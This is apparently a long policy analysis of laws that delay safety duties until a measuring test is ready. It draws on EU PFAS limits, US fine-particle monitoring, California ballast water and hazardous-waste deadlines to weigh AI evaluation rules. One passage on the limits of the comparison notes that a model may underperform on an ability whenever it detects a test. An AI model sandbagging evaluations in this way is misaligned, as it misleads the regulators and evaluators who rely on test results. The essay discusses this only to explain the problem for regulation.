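Judges can make officials explain their decisions, but they review a test only when someone sues, and they may focus on the wrong property. In the airbag case, the Sixth Circuit required the test dummy to give consistent readings but did not decide whether it predicted human injuries. EU courts allow regulators some discretion over complex technical assessments, according to Mougan and colleagues. This reduces the risk that judges will focus on the wrong property, but it also makes a regulator's poor decision harder to overturn.

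Dividing the work is probably best. A panel would publish the error rates, the regulator would decide whether they are low enough for a particular duty, and a court could check that the decision follows from the published evidence. Refusals need review as much as approvals do. When EPA's coordinator recommends against a wastewater method, they have to specify what further information might change the recommendation, and an AI regulator could do the same.

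The finding should also be reversible. If EPA withdraws its old PCB methods, permit holders can keep using them until their permits expire, which for most takes up to five years. That would be far too long for an AI evaluation. The finding could instead lapse after a year unless the regulator renewed it. If it lapsed, companies would still have to report results and keep existing safeguards until a replacement test was ready.

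### Whether readiness is a political judgement

Critics can object that this procedure disguises a political choice as a technical one, and they are partly right, because no experiment can show whether a detection rate of 70 percent is good enough to justify holding back a product. Mougan and colleagues, who want more scientific methods, concede that choosing a balanced evaluation still takes a "scientifically grounded normative judgment".

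Published criteria let the public see that choice. If a regulator announces that a test used to decide which models need added safeguards may miss at most 10 percent of capable models, a consumer group can argue for 5 percent and a trade association for 20. When the results arrive, anyone can check whether the regulator followed its own rule. Critics have much less to dispute when an official merely declares the tools "adequate" or declines to do so.

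Someone who opposes a duty could still use the criteria to delay it, by proposing a limit that no AI test will meet for years and presenting it as ordinary scientific caution. One way to check a proposed limit is to ask whether tests that regulators already use would meet it. The OECD acknowledges that many established toxicity tests came into routine use without formal validation by present-day criteria. When EPA tried out its PCB method in several laboratories in the late 1970s, it had to reject roughly 20 percent of the PCB data for poor accuracy, but it still approved the method. An AI regulator may have good reasons to be stricter, but it should have to explain them.

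## What happened when environmental rules waited for a measuring method

Criteria help a regulator judge an existing test, but a duty that depends on a test can't take effect until someone builds it. Environmental law has faced this problem, with varied results. The European Union made a limit on PFAS in drinking water wait for monitoring guidelines, which came seven months late. The United States made its standard for fine particles in the air wait for a national network of monitors, which took years but was ready roughly when Congress wanted it. California set limits on the organisms in ships' ballast water in 2007 and has still not put them into effect.

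### PFAS in European drinking water

The EU's Drinking Water Directive of 2020 set two limits on PFAS, and only one had to wait for a measuring method. "PFAS Total" caps the whole family at 500 nanograms per litre and "shall only apply once technical guidelines for monitoring this parameter are developed", according to the European Chemicals Agency's page *Quality Criteria for Drinking Water*. "Sum of PFAS", which caps the combined amount of 20 named substances at 100 nanograms per litre, had a fixed date of 12 January 2026. The directive is a useful comparison because it used both approaches on related chemicals.

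The European Commission had to write the guidelines by 12 January 2024. It hired four research institutes, which reviewed the available methods and consulted member states until May 2024, according to the European Commission's *Support for developing and drafting technical guidelines on PFAS substances* (2025). The guidelines appeared on 7 August 2024, almost seven months late. The delay did not postpone the limit, which member states still had to meet by January 2026, but it cut their time to prepare from 24 months to 17.

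The trigger was met although no accurate method was available. In its *Technical guidelines regarding methods of analysis* (2024), the European Commission recommended three methods as stand-ins and stated that none of them could accurately measure total PFAS. The first converts PFAS into a smaller set of acids that laboratories can measure, but some PFAS do not convert, so the result is often too low. The second burns an extract of the water and measures the fluorine, which may also come from other substances. The third uses mass spectrometry to search for a wide range of compounds, but gives only approximate amounts. For most of these methods, laboratories lacked reliable data on how large the errors were and could not show that the methods met the directive's accuracy requirements.

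Much of the difficulty comes from trifluoroacetic acid (TFA), a very small molecule that forms when some refrigerants and pesticides break down. The directive did not define PFAS. The OECD's definition at the time excluded TFA, but a 2021 revision included it. Larsson, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Approaches and limitations of using extractable organofluorine*, found between 92 and 720 nanograms of TFA per litre in 23 samples of Swedish tap water, so TFA alone could exceed the limit of 500 nanograms per litre.

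The Commission recommends that laboratories measure TFA separately and report the total both with and without it. Counting TFA can decide whether a city complies. Larsson and colleagues tested the fluorine method on tap water they collected in Örebro, Sweden, in 2022. With the Commission's conversion factor, their reading comes to about 508 nanograms of PFAS per litre, just over the limit. Without the 305 nanograms of TFA, it would be about 200.

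Subtracting TFA can also produce badly wrong results, because the fluorine method loses much of it during sample preparation. Larsson and colleagues found losses of 36 to 89 percent in six Nordic samples. If a litre of water contains 300 nanograms of TFA and 200 of PFOA, one of the most worrying PFAS, a laboratory that captures all the PFOA but only a fifth of the TFA will report a total of about 240. Subtracting the full 300 nanograms of TFA gives a negative number, which the Commission advises laboratories to mark as inconclusive, even though the water contains twice as much PFOA as the other limit allows for all 20 named substances together.

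TZW, the German Water Centre, advises against the subtraction for this reason in *PFAS in drinking water*, although it was one of the four institutes that worked on the guidelines. In the United States, New Jersey's environmental regulator, NJDEP, concluded that a drinking-water standard for all PFAS was "not currently feasible", partly because the available methods were not sensitive or specific enough to check compliance. NJDEP was judging the methods, whereas the EU's trigger required only that the Commission publish guidelines.

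Both EU limits have been in effect since 12 January 2026, according to the European Commission, but member states can choose to apply either one or both. Germany chose only the limit on the 20 named substances and added a stricter limit of 20 nanograms per litre for four of them, starting in 2028. The wait for PFAS Total has formally ended, but the limit binds water suppliers only in countries that choose it.

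The limit with the fixed date has done better. In 2020, laboratories could not yet buy the reference samples needed to measure two of the 20 substances. By August 2024, Europe had a standard method covering all 20, and laboratories in several countries had tested it together. Average errors for individual substances ranged from 18 to 39 percent, within the 50 percent that the directive allows.

This is some evidence for fixed dates, but the two tasks were very different. Chemists had to measure 20 known substances for one limit and, by TZW's count, a family of around 6.5 million compounds for PFAS Total. A fixed date for PFAS Total would probably not have produced an accurate method by 2026, since Larsson and colleagues reported in May of that year that there was still no standardised one.

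The directive gave people little new protection from PFAS during the wait. The European Union exempted water suppliers from monitoring for either limit until January 2026, and *EU crackdown on ‘forever chemicals’ in drinking water not 'robust' enough* (Gilliver, 2026) reports that systematic monitoring across the EU began only then. Several countries did not wait and already had stricter limits of their own by October 2023, according to EEB (2023), a network of environmental groups. Suppliers could have started measuring some of the 20 substances years earlier, even with imperfect methods, and the results would have shown where the worst contamination was.

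### Fine particles in American air

In July 1997 EPA set its first separate standard for PM2.5, particles less than 2.5 micrometres across. Studies had linked them to asthma, bronchitis and early death. The standard allowed an average of 15 micrograms per cubic metre of air over a year and 65 over 24 hours. At the same time, EPA (1997) specified a reference method for measuring the particles, so a measuring method was ready. But the United States lacked enough monitors and three years of readings from them.

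An American air quality standard applies to factories only indirectly. EPA must first designate the areas where the air is too dirty, and the states then write plans to clean it up. EPA normally has two years to make the designations, or three if it lacks information, so the latest deadline would have been July 2000.

Congress changed this schedule in June 1998. The new law, in the U.S. Code's *Air quality control regions*, required EPA to pay the full cost of a monitoring network, which EPA and the states had to set up by 31 December 1999. After receiving three years of data, each governor had one year to list the state's polluted areas. EPA then had another year to make the final designations, or until 31 December 2005 if that came sooner. The law therefore let the designations wait for monitoring data, but set a final deadline for them.

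The monitoring network was built nearly on time. Congress provided roughly $50 million a year for three years, and most of the 1,200 monitors were in place by January 2000, according to *Particulate Matter (PM2.5)* (2010) by the Congressional Research Service, the research arm of Congress. In January 2004, with three years of data available, Congress replaced the trigger with fixed dates and required EPA to finish the designations by the end of that year, twelve months before the original final deadline. EPA published them on 5 January 2005, and they took effect on 5 April, nearly eight years after the agency had set the standard. After corrections, they covered 39 areas with almost 90 million residents.

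Lawsuits also held up the standard. More than 100 plaintiffs challenged EPA's 1997 rules, and the case reached the Supreme Court, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Particulate Matter Air Quality Standards*. The court ruled largely in EPA's favour in February 2001, when most of the monitors had been running for only about a year. Even without the lawsuits, collecting three years of data and then allowing a year for the governors and a year for EPA would have put the designations in early 2005.

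Even with the readings, states and EPA disagreed about which counties to list as polluted areas. In 2004, 18 states and the District of Columbia proposed 142 counties, while EPA proposed 244. The law also covers places that contribute to a neighbour's pollution, and a monitor cannot show directly how much of the pollution came from the next county. EPA's first final list had 225 counties, but it removed 17 within months because newer data showed that their air met the standard.

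Delays continued after designation. EPA did not issue its main rule on how states should meet the standard until April 2007, a year before the states' plans were due. Areas had to meet the standard by April 2010, with extensions possible until 2015. By June 2010, only 19 of the 39 areas met it. The wait for data therefore accounts for only the first eight years of the delay.

During the wait, older rules still applied to areas with too much PM10, which includes both coarse and fine particles. Federal limits on new car, truck and diesel engines were also due to reduce fine particles from 2004. These measures make it hard to say how many people the delay harmed, because that depends on how much faster states would have cut pollution if EPA had designated the areas in 2000.

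The monitors also made a later round of designations faster. EPA tightened the 24-hour limit to 35 micrograms in October 2006 and published the new designations in November 2009, after about three years instead of seven and a half. The Congressional Research Service notes that EPA used monitoring data from 2006 to 2008, which was possible because the network already existed.

### Ballast water in California

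Ships take on water for stability and later discharge it, often in another part of the world, along with any organisms it contains. California's interim limits cap living organisms in the discharge according to their size, and also cap some bacteria. For example, 100 millilitres of discharge may produce at most 33 colonies of intestinal enterococci when cultured in a laboratory. The final limit is zero detectable living organisms of any size.

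The state used fixed dates instead of a readiness trigger, but it has moved them whenever the technology was not ready. The California State Lands Commission, the agency in charge, adopted the interim limits in regulations in 2007. Marine Link, a shipping news site, reported a postponement in 2013, and laws passed in 2015 and 2019 moved the dates again:

| Change | Interim limits begin | Final limit begins |
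|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 2016 or 2018, depending on the ship | 2020 (unchanged) |
| 2015 | 2020 for new ships, later for others | 2030 |
| 2019 | 2030 | 2040 |

The dates set in 2019 are still in force. The California Legislature's *Public Resources Code section 71205.3* requires ships to meet the interim limits by 1 January 2030 and the final one by 1 January 2040. The final date also appears in the California State Lands Commission's *Express Terms* (2026), a February text of the regulations.

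The agency's official reason for the latest delay was the lack of equipment to treat the water. It had concluded in each of six reports to the legislature that no available technology would let ships meet the limits, according to the California State Lands Commission's *Initial Statement of Reasons*. The case is therefore mainly about ships having no way to comply, and only partly about measurement.

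Even with better equipment, "zero detectable" would be hard to enforce unless the law specified how much water to test. Suppose a ship discharges water with one living organism per cubic metre, spread at random. An inspector has about a 1 percent chance of finding one in 10 litres and about a 63 percent chance in a full cubic metre. The same ship could therefore pass one inspection and fail the other, and testing more water would make the limit stricter without any change in the law.

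Ships still face some limits in the meantime. The 2019 law required California to adopt the federal ballast water standards, which the US Coast Guard also enforces. They became part of California's regulations on 1 January 2022, according to the California State Lands Commission's *California adopts federal ballast water discharge standards* (2021). These standards protect the coast from some invasions, but they may have made it easier for legislators to put off the stricter limits.

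The agency must report on the technology again 18 months before each date, so its report for the interim limits is due by July 2028. That leaves legislators time to postpone the limits again. Supporters of fixed dates argue that a deadline is more secure when postponing it requires a new law, as seems to have been the case with Europe's cosmetics ban in 2013. That requirement did not prevent California's postponements in 2015 and 2019.

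### What the three waits have in common

| | PFAS Total (EU) | Fine particles (US) | Ballast water (California) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What was missing** | A way to measure the whole family | Three years of readings | Equipment able to meet the limits |
| **Deadline for supplying it** | January 2024, for guidelines | End of 1999, for monitors | Only for reports on progress |
| **Body responsible** | European Commission | EPA, with the states | State agency, for the reports only |
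| **Public money** | For drafting the guidelines | Full cost of the network | For the agency's reviews |
| **Interim duty** | No EU duty to monitor; some national limits | Older rules on PM10 | Federal standards, in state rules since 2022 |
| **Length of the wait** | Five years | Nearly eight years | 19 years so far |
| **Outcome** | Limit in effect but optional, with no accurate method | Polluted areas designated, then slow clean-up | Limits due in 2030 and 2040 |

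These cases are not a random sample, so they cannot show how often such waits end. But they show that a duty tied to measurement can take effect, as the fine-particle designations did, and that a trigger can be met while the measuring method is still poor.

In Europe and in the fine-particle case, a named body had a deadline and money to supply what was missing. California's agency had to review treatment equipment but did not have to produce any. The deadline and money probably helped in the fine-particle case, since most of the monitors were running within weeks of the date Congress had set. But California's task was also much harder. EPA had a working method and needed to buy and install monitors, while ship owners needed equipment that did not exist. These three cases therefore can't show how much of the difference in outcomes came from the design of the laws.

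The wording of the trigger also seems to matter. Congress asked for three years of readings taken with an approved method, which EPA could not supply without measuring the air. The EU asked only for guidelines, so the Commission could meet the condition by describing methods that did not work well. An AI law that waited for "guidance on evaluation" could likewise take effect before the tests worked well. A trigger that required several laboratories to test a set number of models and publish their error rates would be harder to satisfy by issuing a document alone.

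Regulators can also gather data before they set a limit. The EU is considering this for PFAS in rivers, lakes and groundwater. A paper released by the Council of the EU describes a proposal that encourages member states to measure total PFAS with the methods in the 2024 guidelines, so that the Commission can use the results when it considers a limit. The readings will be imprecise, but nobody would be penalized for them. The closest equivalent for AI would be for developers to run immature tests and publish the results while researchers improve the tests, as supporters of early reporting duties suggest.

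### Where the comparison with AI fails

A pollutant stays the same while chemists learn to detect it, so each improvement in the method lasts. The mix of chemicals in the environment can change, and so can their legal definition, as happened with TFA, but both change slowly compared with AI.

That pace makes a long period of data collection much less useful for AI. EPA can learn a good deal about the air a city's residents will breathe next year from three years of readings there, but three years of results from one AI model would mostly describe a product its developer had already replaced. An AI trigger could instead require a test to work on several successive generations of models, which would at least show whether the test still works as models change.

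Air and water also do not react to being measured, although the companies that pollute them sometimes do, as Volkswagen did with its diesel engines. AI evaluators have to deal with reactions from both the developer, which may train a model on the test questions, and the model, which may behave differently when it detects a test. Taking more measurements does not solve this. A three-year average of particle readings smooths out unusually windy or smoky days because those errors go in both directions. But if a model underperforms on an ability whenever it detects a test, repeating the same kind of test a thousand times will still give results that are too low.

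AI is easier to deal with in some ways. EPA needed 1,200 monitors across the country and had to wait for the seasons to pass. An evaluator can run some cyber tests in less than a day, and only a few companies make the most capable models. The eight years EPA took are therefore a poor forecast for those cyber tests. They may be a better forecast for tests of biological uplift, which require large, months-long trials with human participants.

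The harm from waiting also builds up differently for fine particles and AI. Fine particles damage health day after day, so each extra year of delay adds roughly another year of illness and early deaths. The worst harms that people fear from AI would come from a single event, which might never happen or might happen in the first month of the wait. Ballast water is closer to AI, because one discharge can introduce a species that nobody can remove. A regulator waiting for an AI test therefore cannot assume that each extra year adds a modest, predictable amount of harm, and has more reason than EPA had to require safeguards in the meantime.

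## Whether companies would slow the development of tests

Rules on fine-particle pollution had to wait for monitors, which public agencies set up. AI regulators would depend much more on the companies they regulate, because those companies own the models and employ many of the people who know how to test them. If a duty starts only when a test is ready, a company that helps finish the test makes its own compliance costs start sooner.

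### What helping costs a company

Suppose a safety duty would cost a company €2 million a month. The company could get the test finished six months sooner by spending €3 million to lend engineers and give evaluators access to its models. If the duty takes effect only when the test is ready, with no latest start date, it would also start six months sooner and cost the company another €12 million, bringing the total cost of helping to €15 million.

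Now suppose the law imposes a stricter default duty, costing the company €3 million a month, until the test is ready and the ordinary duty replaces it. The ordinary duty costs €1 million a month less, so finishing the test six months sooner would save the company €6 million. After paying €3 million to help develop the test, it would be €3 million better off.

| | Readiness trigger | Stricter default duty |
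|---|---|---|
| Cost of helping | €3 million | €3 million |
| Change in duty costs over six months | €12 million more | €6 million less |
| Result for the company | €15 million worse off | €3 million better off |

The default duty doesn't have to be much stricter than the ordinary one. At €2.5 million a month, the company would break even, because it would save €500,000 a month for six months.

On the same figures, the company could spend up to €12 million under the trigger on lawyers and experts critical of the test to delay it by six months, and still not lose money. Under the default duty, every month of delay would cost the company €1 million.

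One company's saving may be too small to pay for a test. If a test cost €10 million to develop, no company would develop it alone to save €6 million. Five companies facing the same default duty would save €30 million between them, so they would have good reason to share the cost. But they would gain as soon as the regulator declared the test ready, even if the test was poor.

### Chemical companies and the cost of knowing

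The legal scholar Wagner argues in *Commons Ignorance* (2004) that American environmental law gives companies good reasons not to study the harm they cause. Safety research is expensive and rarely shows that a product is completely safe. Customers can't easily check a company's safety claims, so good results add few sales. A bad result can lead to stricter regulation and to lawsuits from injured people who would otherwise have lacked the evidence to sue.

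Wagner also applies the argument to test methods. She writes that public money pays for most work on methods for assessing harm, while companies mainly criticise the results. The EPA spent more than 13 years on a rule requiring companies to test certain chemicals for damage to the nervous system. The final rule, issued in 1993, covered ten chemicals and only some of the effects that worried the agency.

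Of the 20 commenters Wagner lists on EPA's 1991 proposal for that rule, 14 were chemical companies or their trade groups. Some submissions included additional studies for EPA to consider, so the comments were not all obstruction. We can't tell from the list how much of the delay the companies caused.

The main American chemicals law, the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, made it easy for companies to remain ignorant of their chemicals' risks, because EPA often needed evidence of a risk before it could require tests. EPA had to find that a chemical might pose an unreasonable risk, or that companies made large quantities of it and substantial amounts could reach people or the environment. It also had to find that existing data were insufficient and that testing was necessary.

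When EPA began reviewing chemicals in 1979, about 62,000 were already in use. EPA had used its power to require testing for fewer than 200 of them, according to *Chemical Regulation* (2005), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. An earlier GAO audit, *Toxic Substances*, found that EPA had received test results for only 22 chemicals since 1976. Companies had to notify EPA before making a new chemical but did not have to test it first, and EPA officials told GAO that companies typically didn't.

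Companies produced some data without a legal order. Under a programme that began in 1998, they started volunteering basic test data on about 2,800 chemicals made or imported in large amounts. But the industry had not agreed to test 300 of the chemicals on the programme's original list, and GAO doubted that the programme would give EPA enough information to assess the chemicals' risks.

The European Union's 2006 chemicals regulation, REACH, bars a company from making or selling a chemical in the EU until it has completed any registration the law requires (Article 5, *No data, no market*, 2006). GAO's *Chemical Regulation* (2007) explains that companies must supply data on chemicals they make above certain volumes, and must sometimes develop the data themselves. For the most worrying chemicals, they generally have to show that they can control the risks. A company that delays supplying the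 required data therefore loses sales.

GAO compared the two laws just after REACH took effect, so the comparison covers their requirements but provides little evidence about the quality of the resulting data. Making a company run an established test is also easier than making it help invent one. Congress amended the American law in 2016, but GAO later warned that EPA still lacked the capacity to assess chemicals effectively, according to National Law Review. AI regulators with strong legal powers could have the same problem if they had too few staff to use them.

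Wagner also gives an example that supports the calculation for a default duty. EPA assumes that even the smallest dose of many cancer-causing chemicals does some harm. Further research could only make such a chemical look safer, so companies jointly paid for it. Wagner credits this research with some of the advances in understanding how pollutants cause cancer. In 2000 a federal appeals court struck down EPA's limit of zero for one drinking-water contaminant because the best available evidence suggested that there was a safe level.

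Those companies were paying for research that might clear their products. A default duty for AI would similarly lead companies to fund tests that their models are likely to pass. Before accepting such a test, a regulator would need to check that dangerous models fail it.

### Company influence on European AI standards

Companies play a large part in writing the European standards whose missed deadlines led to the proposed trigger. CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of their joint AI committee's members. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, identified 143 members from LinkedIn and other public sources in *Bias baked in* (2025). Of these, 54 represented companies and 24 represented consultancies, a combined 55 percent. Only 13 came from civil society.

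The count is incomplete, since the Commission told the group that more than 200 experts were involved. It may also be skewed, because consultants have a commercial reason to advertise their committee work on LinkedIn. But even if none of the missing members worked for a company or consultancy, the 78 who did would make up almost 40 percent of a committee of 200. The Commission acknowledged that industry had a majority and said technical standards need industry's expertise.

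National delegations cast the formal votes. A large company can join the national standards bodies of several countries where it has offices, while a small one may be able to afford only one. Corporate Europe Observatory reported that Microsoft employees regularly led at least three delegations, although a delegation's leader must present the position its national body has agreed.

The group's most specific example of delay involves the standard on quality management. Large American technology companies wanted to use ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard. Other experts objected that it covers how an organisation is run, whereas the AI Act regulates products. The Commission agreed that it did not fit the Act, partly because it deals with risks to the organisation and not to people's health, safety and rights. The dispute delayed the start of work by more than a year, and some interviewees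 suspected that large technology companies wanted such delays.

But adopting a finished standard, as the companies wanted, would have been the quickest option, which suggests that they wanted an easy standard more than a late one. At the time, the AI Act had a fixed starting date, so a late standard would delay the rules only if lawmakers changed the date, as they eventually did. The quality management standard was also the first to come out, so this dispute does little to explain why the others are later still.

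The lobbying over the EU's trigger is also ambiguous evidence. CCIA Europe, whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta according to Niestadt, asked for fixed dates instead. It proposed the latest dates that the trigger would have allowed, which would give its members the longest possible delay without their having to slow the standards. Its request therefore doesn't show that they would have been unwilling to slow the standards under the trigger.

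### Evidence in comments to American regulators

Companies can also influence AI rules by responding when American agencies ask for public comments. In principle, they could submit so much technical material that officials struggle to deal with it, a tactic known as information capture. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of this in 2,664 comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information.

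They found little evidence that comments alone give companies this kind of control. A company comment of typical length cited about four sources, while a university comment of the same length cited between nine and ten. Only individuals cited fewer sources than companies. Companies were also no more likely than other organisations to cite their own work. They may leave some of the formal argument to trade associations, which cited more than three times as many legal sources.

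Tran and colleagues argue that this conflicts with companies' own calls for evidence-based policy, and they describe those calls as "a potential delay tactic". But their data can't establish a motive. They counted citations without examining what each one was for, and they excluded extra attachments, where a company might have put its own technical reports. They also did not measure whether the comments changed any rule. The study is reasonable evidence that companies were not overwhelming agencies with references, but weak evidence about whether they were helping to build tests.

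### Reasons for AI companies to build tests

AI companies have uses for tests beyond complying with the law. OpenAI and Anthropic both tie safeguards to evaluation results, so their staff need those results before a release. Companies have also supported outside testing. In one test, OpenAI's models attacked the British government's hardest cyber range with the models' safeguards switched off, which an outside evaluator could not easily have arranged without the company.

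Several developers have published the frameworks they use to judge dangerous abilities and named many of the benchmarks they run. Other researchers can then criticise those choices, as the reviewers did when they found almost no questions about loss of control.

Anthropic's old policy worked much like the default duty in the example, so the company had a reason to want a test that could show the risk was low. But the company's randomised trial on biological weapons was inconclusive, so an incentive can lead companies to fund research without producing such a test.

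A company's spending on its own evaluations does not show that it would help a regulator. If a safety duty takes effect only when a public test is ready, a company could gain most by building a good test and keeping it private. It would learn what its models can do without bringing the duty into effect.

Outsiders can't always build the test, because companies control much of the access this requires. For example, researchers have to apply to use the detector for OpenAI's text watermark. A company that wanted to slow a test could refuse such requests or take months to answer them. Bad faith would be hard to prove, since companies have good reasons to limit who can use a detector or a model without safeguards.

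### Telling obstruction from neglect and difficulty

A test can be late because companies obstruct it, nobody prioritizes it, or the problem is hard. Obstruction is difficult to prove even when a government suspects it. In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued the four largest American carmakers and their trade association. It alleged that they had conspired since 1953 to delay pollution-control devices, according to the history website The Pop History Dig. According to Time's *Autos cooperation or conspiracy*, the government said the carmakers fitted the devices only because companies outside the industry had developed similar ones. The carmakers denied wrongdoing.

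The government's case, which alleged 16 years of obstruction, ended in a settlement that October without establishing whether the carmakers had delayed anything. When the parties later agreed to change the settlement's terms, the US District Court for the Central District of California's *Modified Final Judgment* (1982) noted that there had been no testimony, trial or finding of fact. In related lawsuits, the plaintiffs conceded that they were not trying to prove any specific delay, according to the 1973 opinion *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution*.

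Internal documents would be the best evidence of obstruction, as they were against the tobacco industry. Without them, a regulator could compare how much a company helps with different tests. If the company lends staff and models for tests with no legal consequences but gives less help with tests that would bring a duty into effect, the duty is probably the reason.

The regulator could also look at whether a company's criticism comes with suggestions for improvement. According to Wagner, rat poison manufacturers appeared to challenge almost every part of an EPA assessment of the harm to wildlife without saying how to improve it. A company that does this repeatedly gives the regulator a reason to look more closely, though it isn't proof of bad faith, since a critic can be right that a method is flawed without knowing how to fix it.

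Money and a deadline should bring progress fairly quickly on a test that has been neglected, as they did with the fine-particle monitors. But if the science is hard, even researchers with nothing to gain from delay will be stuck. Chemists, for example, still have no standard method for measuring total PFAS. In AI, *Standardised bias?* notes that methods for detecting and reducing bias are far from settled, so a standards committee may be unable to agree on them.

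The European committee has tried to work faster by adopting a new calendar with strict time limits for resolving comments on drafts, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The limits should help if long arguments were causing the delay, but they will do much less if nobody knows how to measure bias well enough to write a standard.

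These causes can also combine. If the people best able to solve a hard problem are busy with other work, the test may stay unfinished even though the company hasn't obstructed it. A readiness trigger gives the company no financial reason to reassign them. A law that changed this incentive could therefore speed up a test even if no company had acted in bad faith.

### When a company wants the test early

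Some companies may instead want a regulator to declare a test ready too soon. Suppose the company that would lose €15 million by helping already has safeguards that pass the test, while its competitors would need a year to catch up. If the duty took effect early and the company made more than €2.5 million a month in extra profit from its competitors' customers, it would more than recover the €15 million in six months.

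Puller (2006) modelled a similar choice for companies whose innovations can lead a regulator to tighten a standard. The stricter standard raises the innovating company's own costs, which Puller calls the ratchet effect, but it may also raise its rivals' costs. Whether the company wants the stricter standard depends on which effect is larger. One AI company could therefore support a test that another opposes, even if both agree on how well it works.

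An early start benefits the public if the test is good, but a company that helps write a test can also shape it to suit its own models. An expert from the Irish Council for Civil Liberties told Corporate Europe Observatory that companies try to bring standards close to their internal policies, and that those who already have a policy "can set the frame". A smaller competitor might then have to rebuild its procedures to match. *Designing Innovation Friendly Regulation* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, warns that poorly designed regulation can protect established companies in this way and discourage experimentation.

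A stricter default duty would increase the pressure on the regulator to declare the test ready early, because every company would save money once it did. The regulator could check whether a test favours the companies that designed it by trying it on other companies' models. If the test flagged those models much more often than independent experts thought it should, the regulator would have a good reason to send it back.

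## How law can stop a deferral from becoming permanent

A stricter default duty removes a company's reason to slow a test, but a safety duty can also fail to take effect because an official never decides whether the test is ready. The remedies for this depend mainly on how the legislature worded the deferral.

### Laws that wait for an official

American courts have long let Congress make a law's effect depend on a finding by the executive. In *Field v. Clark* (1892), the Supreme Court upheld a tariff law that told the President to suspend duty-free imports of goods such as sugar and coffee from any country whose own tariffs he found unfair. The Court reasoned that Congress had made the policy and the President only had to determine the fact that would put it into effect. In *J.W. Hampton v. United States* (1928), another tariff case, the Court required Congress to give the official an "intelligible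 principle" to follow.

Even a vague readiness trigger would probably meet this requirement. When companies challenged the fine-particle standard, the court accepted an instruction to set limits "requisite to protect the public health", which is hardly more precise than asking whether tests are "adequate". So American constitutional law probably won't force a legislature to define readiness. These cases establish only that an official may act on a finding, so they don't help someone who wants an official to make one.

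In Britain, many provisions start only when a minister makes an order. The Criminal Justice Act 1988 gave victims of violent crime compensation calculated like court damages, but only from a day that the Home Secretary "may" appoint. No Home Secretary appointed one, and in 1993 the government announced that it never would. It planned a less generous scheme of fixed payments instead. The Fire Brigades Union, some of whose members had been victims, went to court.

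In 1995 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled by a majority that the minister had acted unlawfully. He had to keep considering whether to start the scheme in the Act, and he could not set up a conflicting one. But he had no enforceable duty to start it by a particular date. Parliament repealed the unused sections later that year, so the scheme never began. Under a similar law, a regulator could review an AI test every year, reject it each time and never have to start the duty.

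### Long-stop dates and their exceptions

There is little evidence of how well long-stop dates hold, because the EU dropped its AI trigger before using it and Congress replaced the trigger for fine particles with earlier fixed dates.

A long-stop date achieves little if the duty cannot work without the missing test, as with the EU's limit on total PFAS. A law therefore has to specify what companies must do on that date if there is still no test.

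Generous exceptions can also let a duty be delayed long past its set date. Congress kept exceptions narrow in its 1984 amendments to the hazardous-waste law, which banned companies from disposing of untreated hazardous waste on land, such as in landfills, from a series of set dates. Under the U.S. Code's *Standards applicable to owners and operators of hazardous waste treatment*, EPA can postpone the ban for a particular waste if there is too little capacity to treat it, but only until the earliest date on which enough capacity will exist, and for no more than two years. A single company can get an extension of up to a year, renewable once, if it has a binding contract for treatment capacity and the delay is outside its control.

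Tying extensions to evidence changed which ones EPA proposed. In April 1988 EPA proposed two-year extensions for 16 types of waste, according to its *Land Disposal Restrictions for First Third Scheduled Wastes* (1988). A month later, with new survey data on treatment plants, the agency withdrew nine of those proposals and added one. An AI regulator could similarly give extra time to a developer that had already ordered the required security equipment and refuse it to one that hadn't started.

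### Default duties in hazardous-waste law

Congress had reason to be strict with EPA. A 1976 law gave the agency 18 months to write its hazardous-waste rules, and it missed the deadline. In January 1979 a federal court ordered EPA to finish by the end of that year, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Illinois v. Costle* (1979). By November 1981 the court had granted four extensions, and EPA was asking for two more years to write the rules on land disposal. The court refused, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Illinois v. Gorsuch* (1982).

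By GAO's count, Congress set EPA 76 deadlines in the 1984 amendments and attached "hammers" to eight of them. A hammer is a duty that takes effect automatically if the agency is late. The strictest hammer for land disposal was a complete ban. EPA could prevent it by issuing treatment standards, which let companies dispose of a waste on land once they had made it less toxic or less likely to spread.

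| Wastes | Deadline | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Solvents and dioxins | 8 November 1986 | EPA published standards on 7 November. |
| Certain liquids and other wastes, including cyanides, metals and PCBs | 8 July 1987 | EPA set some standards that day. The automatic ban took effect for cyanides, metals and some others. |
| First third of the remaining list | 8 August 1988 | EPA set standards for some. A milder default covered the rest. |
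| Second third | 8 June 1989 | EPA set standards for some. The milder default covered others. |
| Everything else on the list | 8 May 1990 | EPA issued the last rule that day. |
| Wastes listed after November 1984 | Six months after listing, with no hammer | EPA missed the deadlines, and an environmental group sued. |

Under the milder default, companies could still put untreated waste in a landfill or pond if the site had a double liner, leak collection and groundwater monitoring, or gave equivalent protection. They also had to certify that they had looked for treatment and found no practical alternative. Congress had scheduled a complete ban to replace this default in May 1990.

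EPA issued a rule on or close to every deadline that had a hammer, although EPA's *Chronology of Rules and Regulations Published in the Federal Register* (2020) shows that the last three rules were published nine, 15 and 24 days after their deadlines. For the newer wastes, which had no hammer, the first major set of standards came out in August 1992, under a timetable agreed in the lawsuit. Because the same agency was doing the same kind of work under the same law, the contrast is good evidence that hammers speed up rulemaking.

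However, EPA may have met the deadlines with hammers partly by neglecting the newer wastes. The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay* describes a case study in which hammers led an agency to neglect its other duties and left too little time for some scientific questions. According to EPA's *Historical Information about the Hazardous Waste Land Disposal Restrictions (LDR) Program*, a court found fault with the last of the hammer-driven rules because it did not deal with other hazardous substances that some wastes might contain. It is unclear whether haste caused that mistake.

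EPA also had an easier task than the builders of an AI test. It based many of its standards on the known results of burning the waste, as it explained when it issued the last rule (EPA 1990). A hammer can make an agency finish writing a rule, but scientists would still have to work out how to measure whether a model helps someone make a weapon.

A default also needs inspectors to enforce it. Another provision in the 1984 amendments required land disposal sites to certify compliance with the law by November 1985 or close. Of 1,538 sites, 995 did not certify. Federal auditors checked 458 of those 995 and found that, less than two months before their closure deadline, only two had closed. EPA officials blamed a lack of resources.

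### How a default changes the argument over a rule

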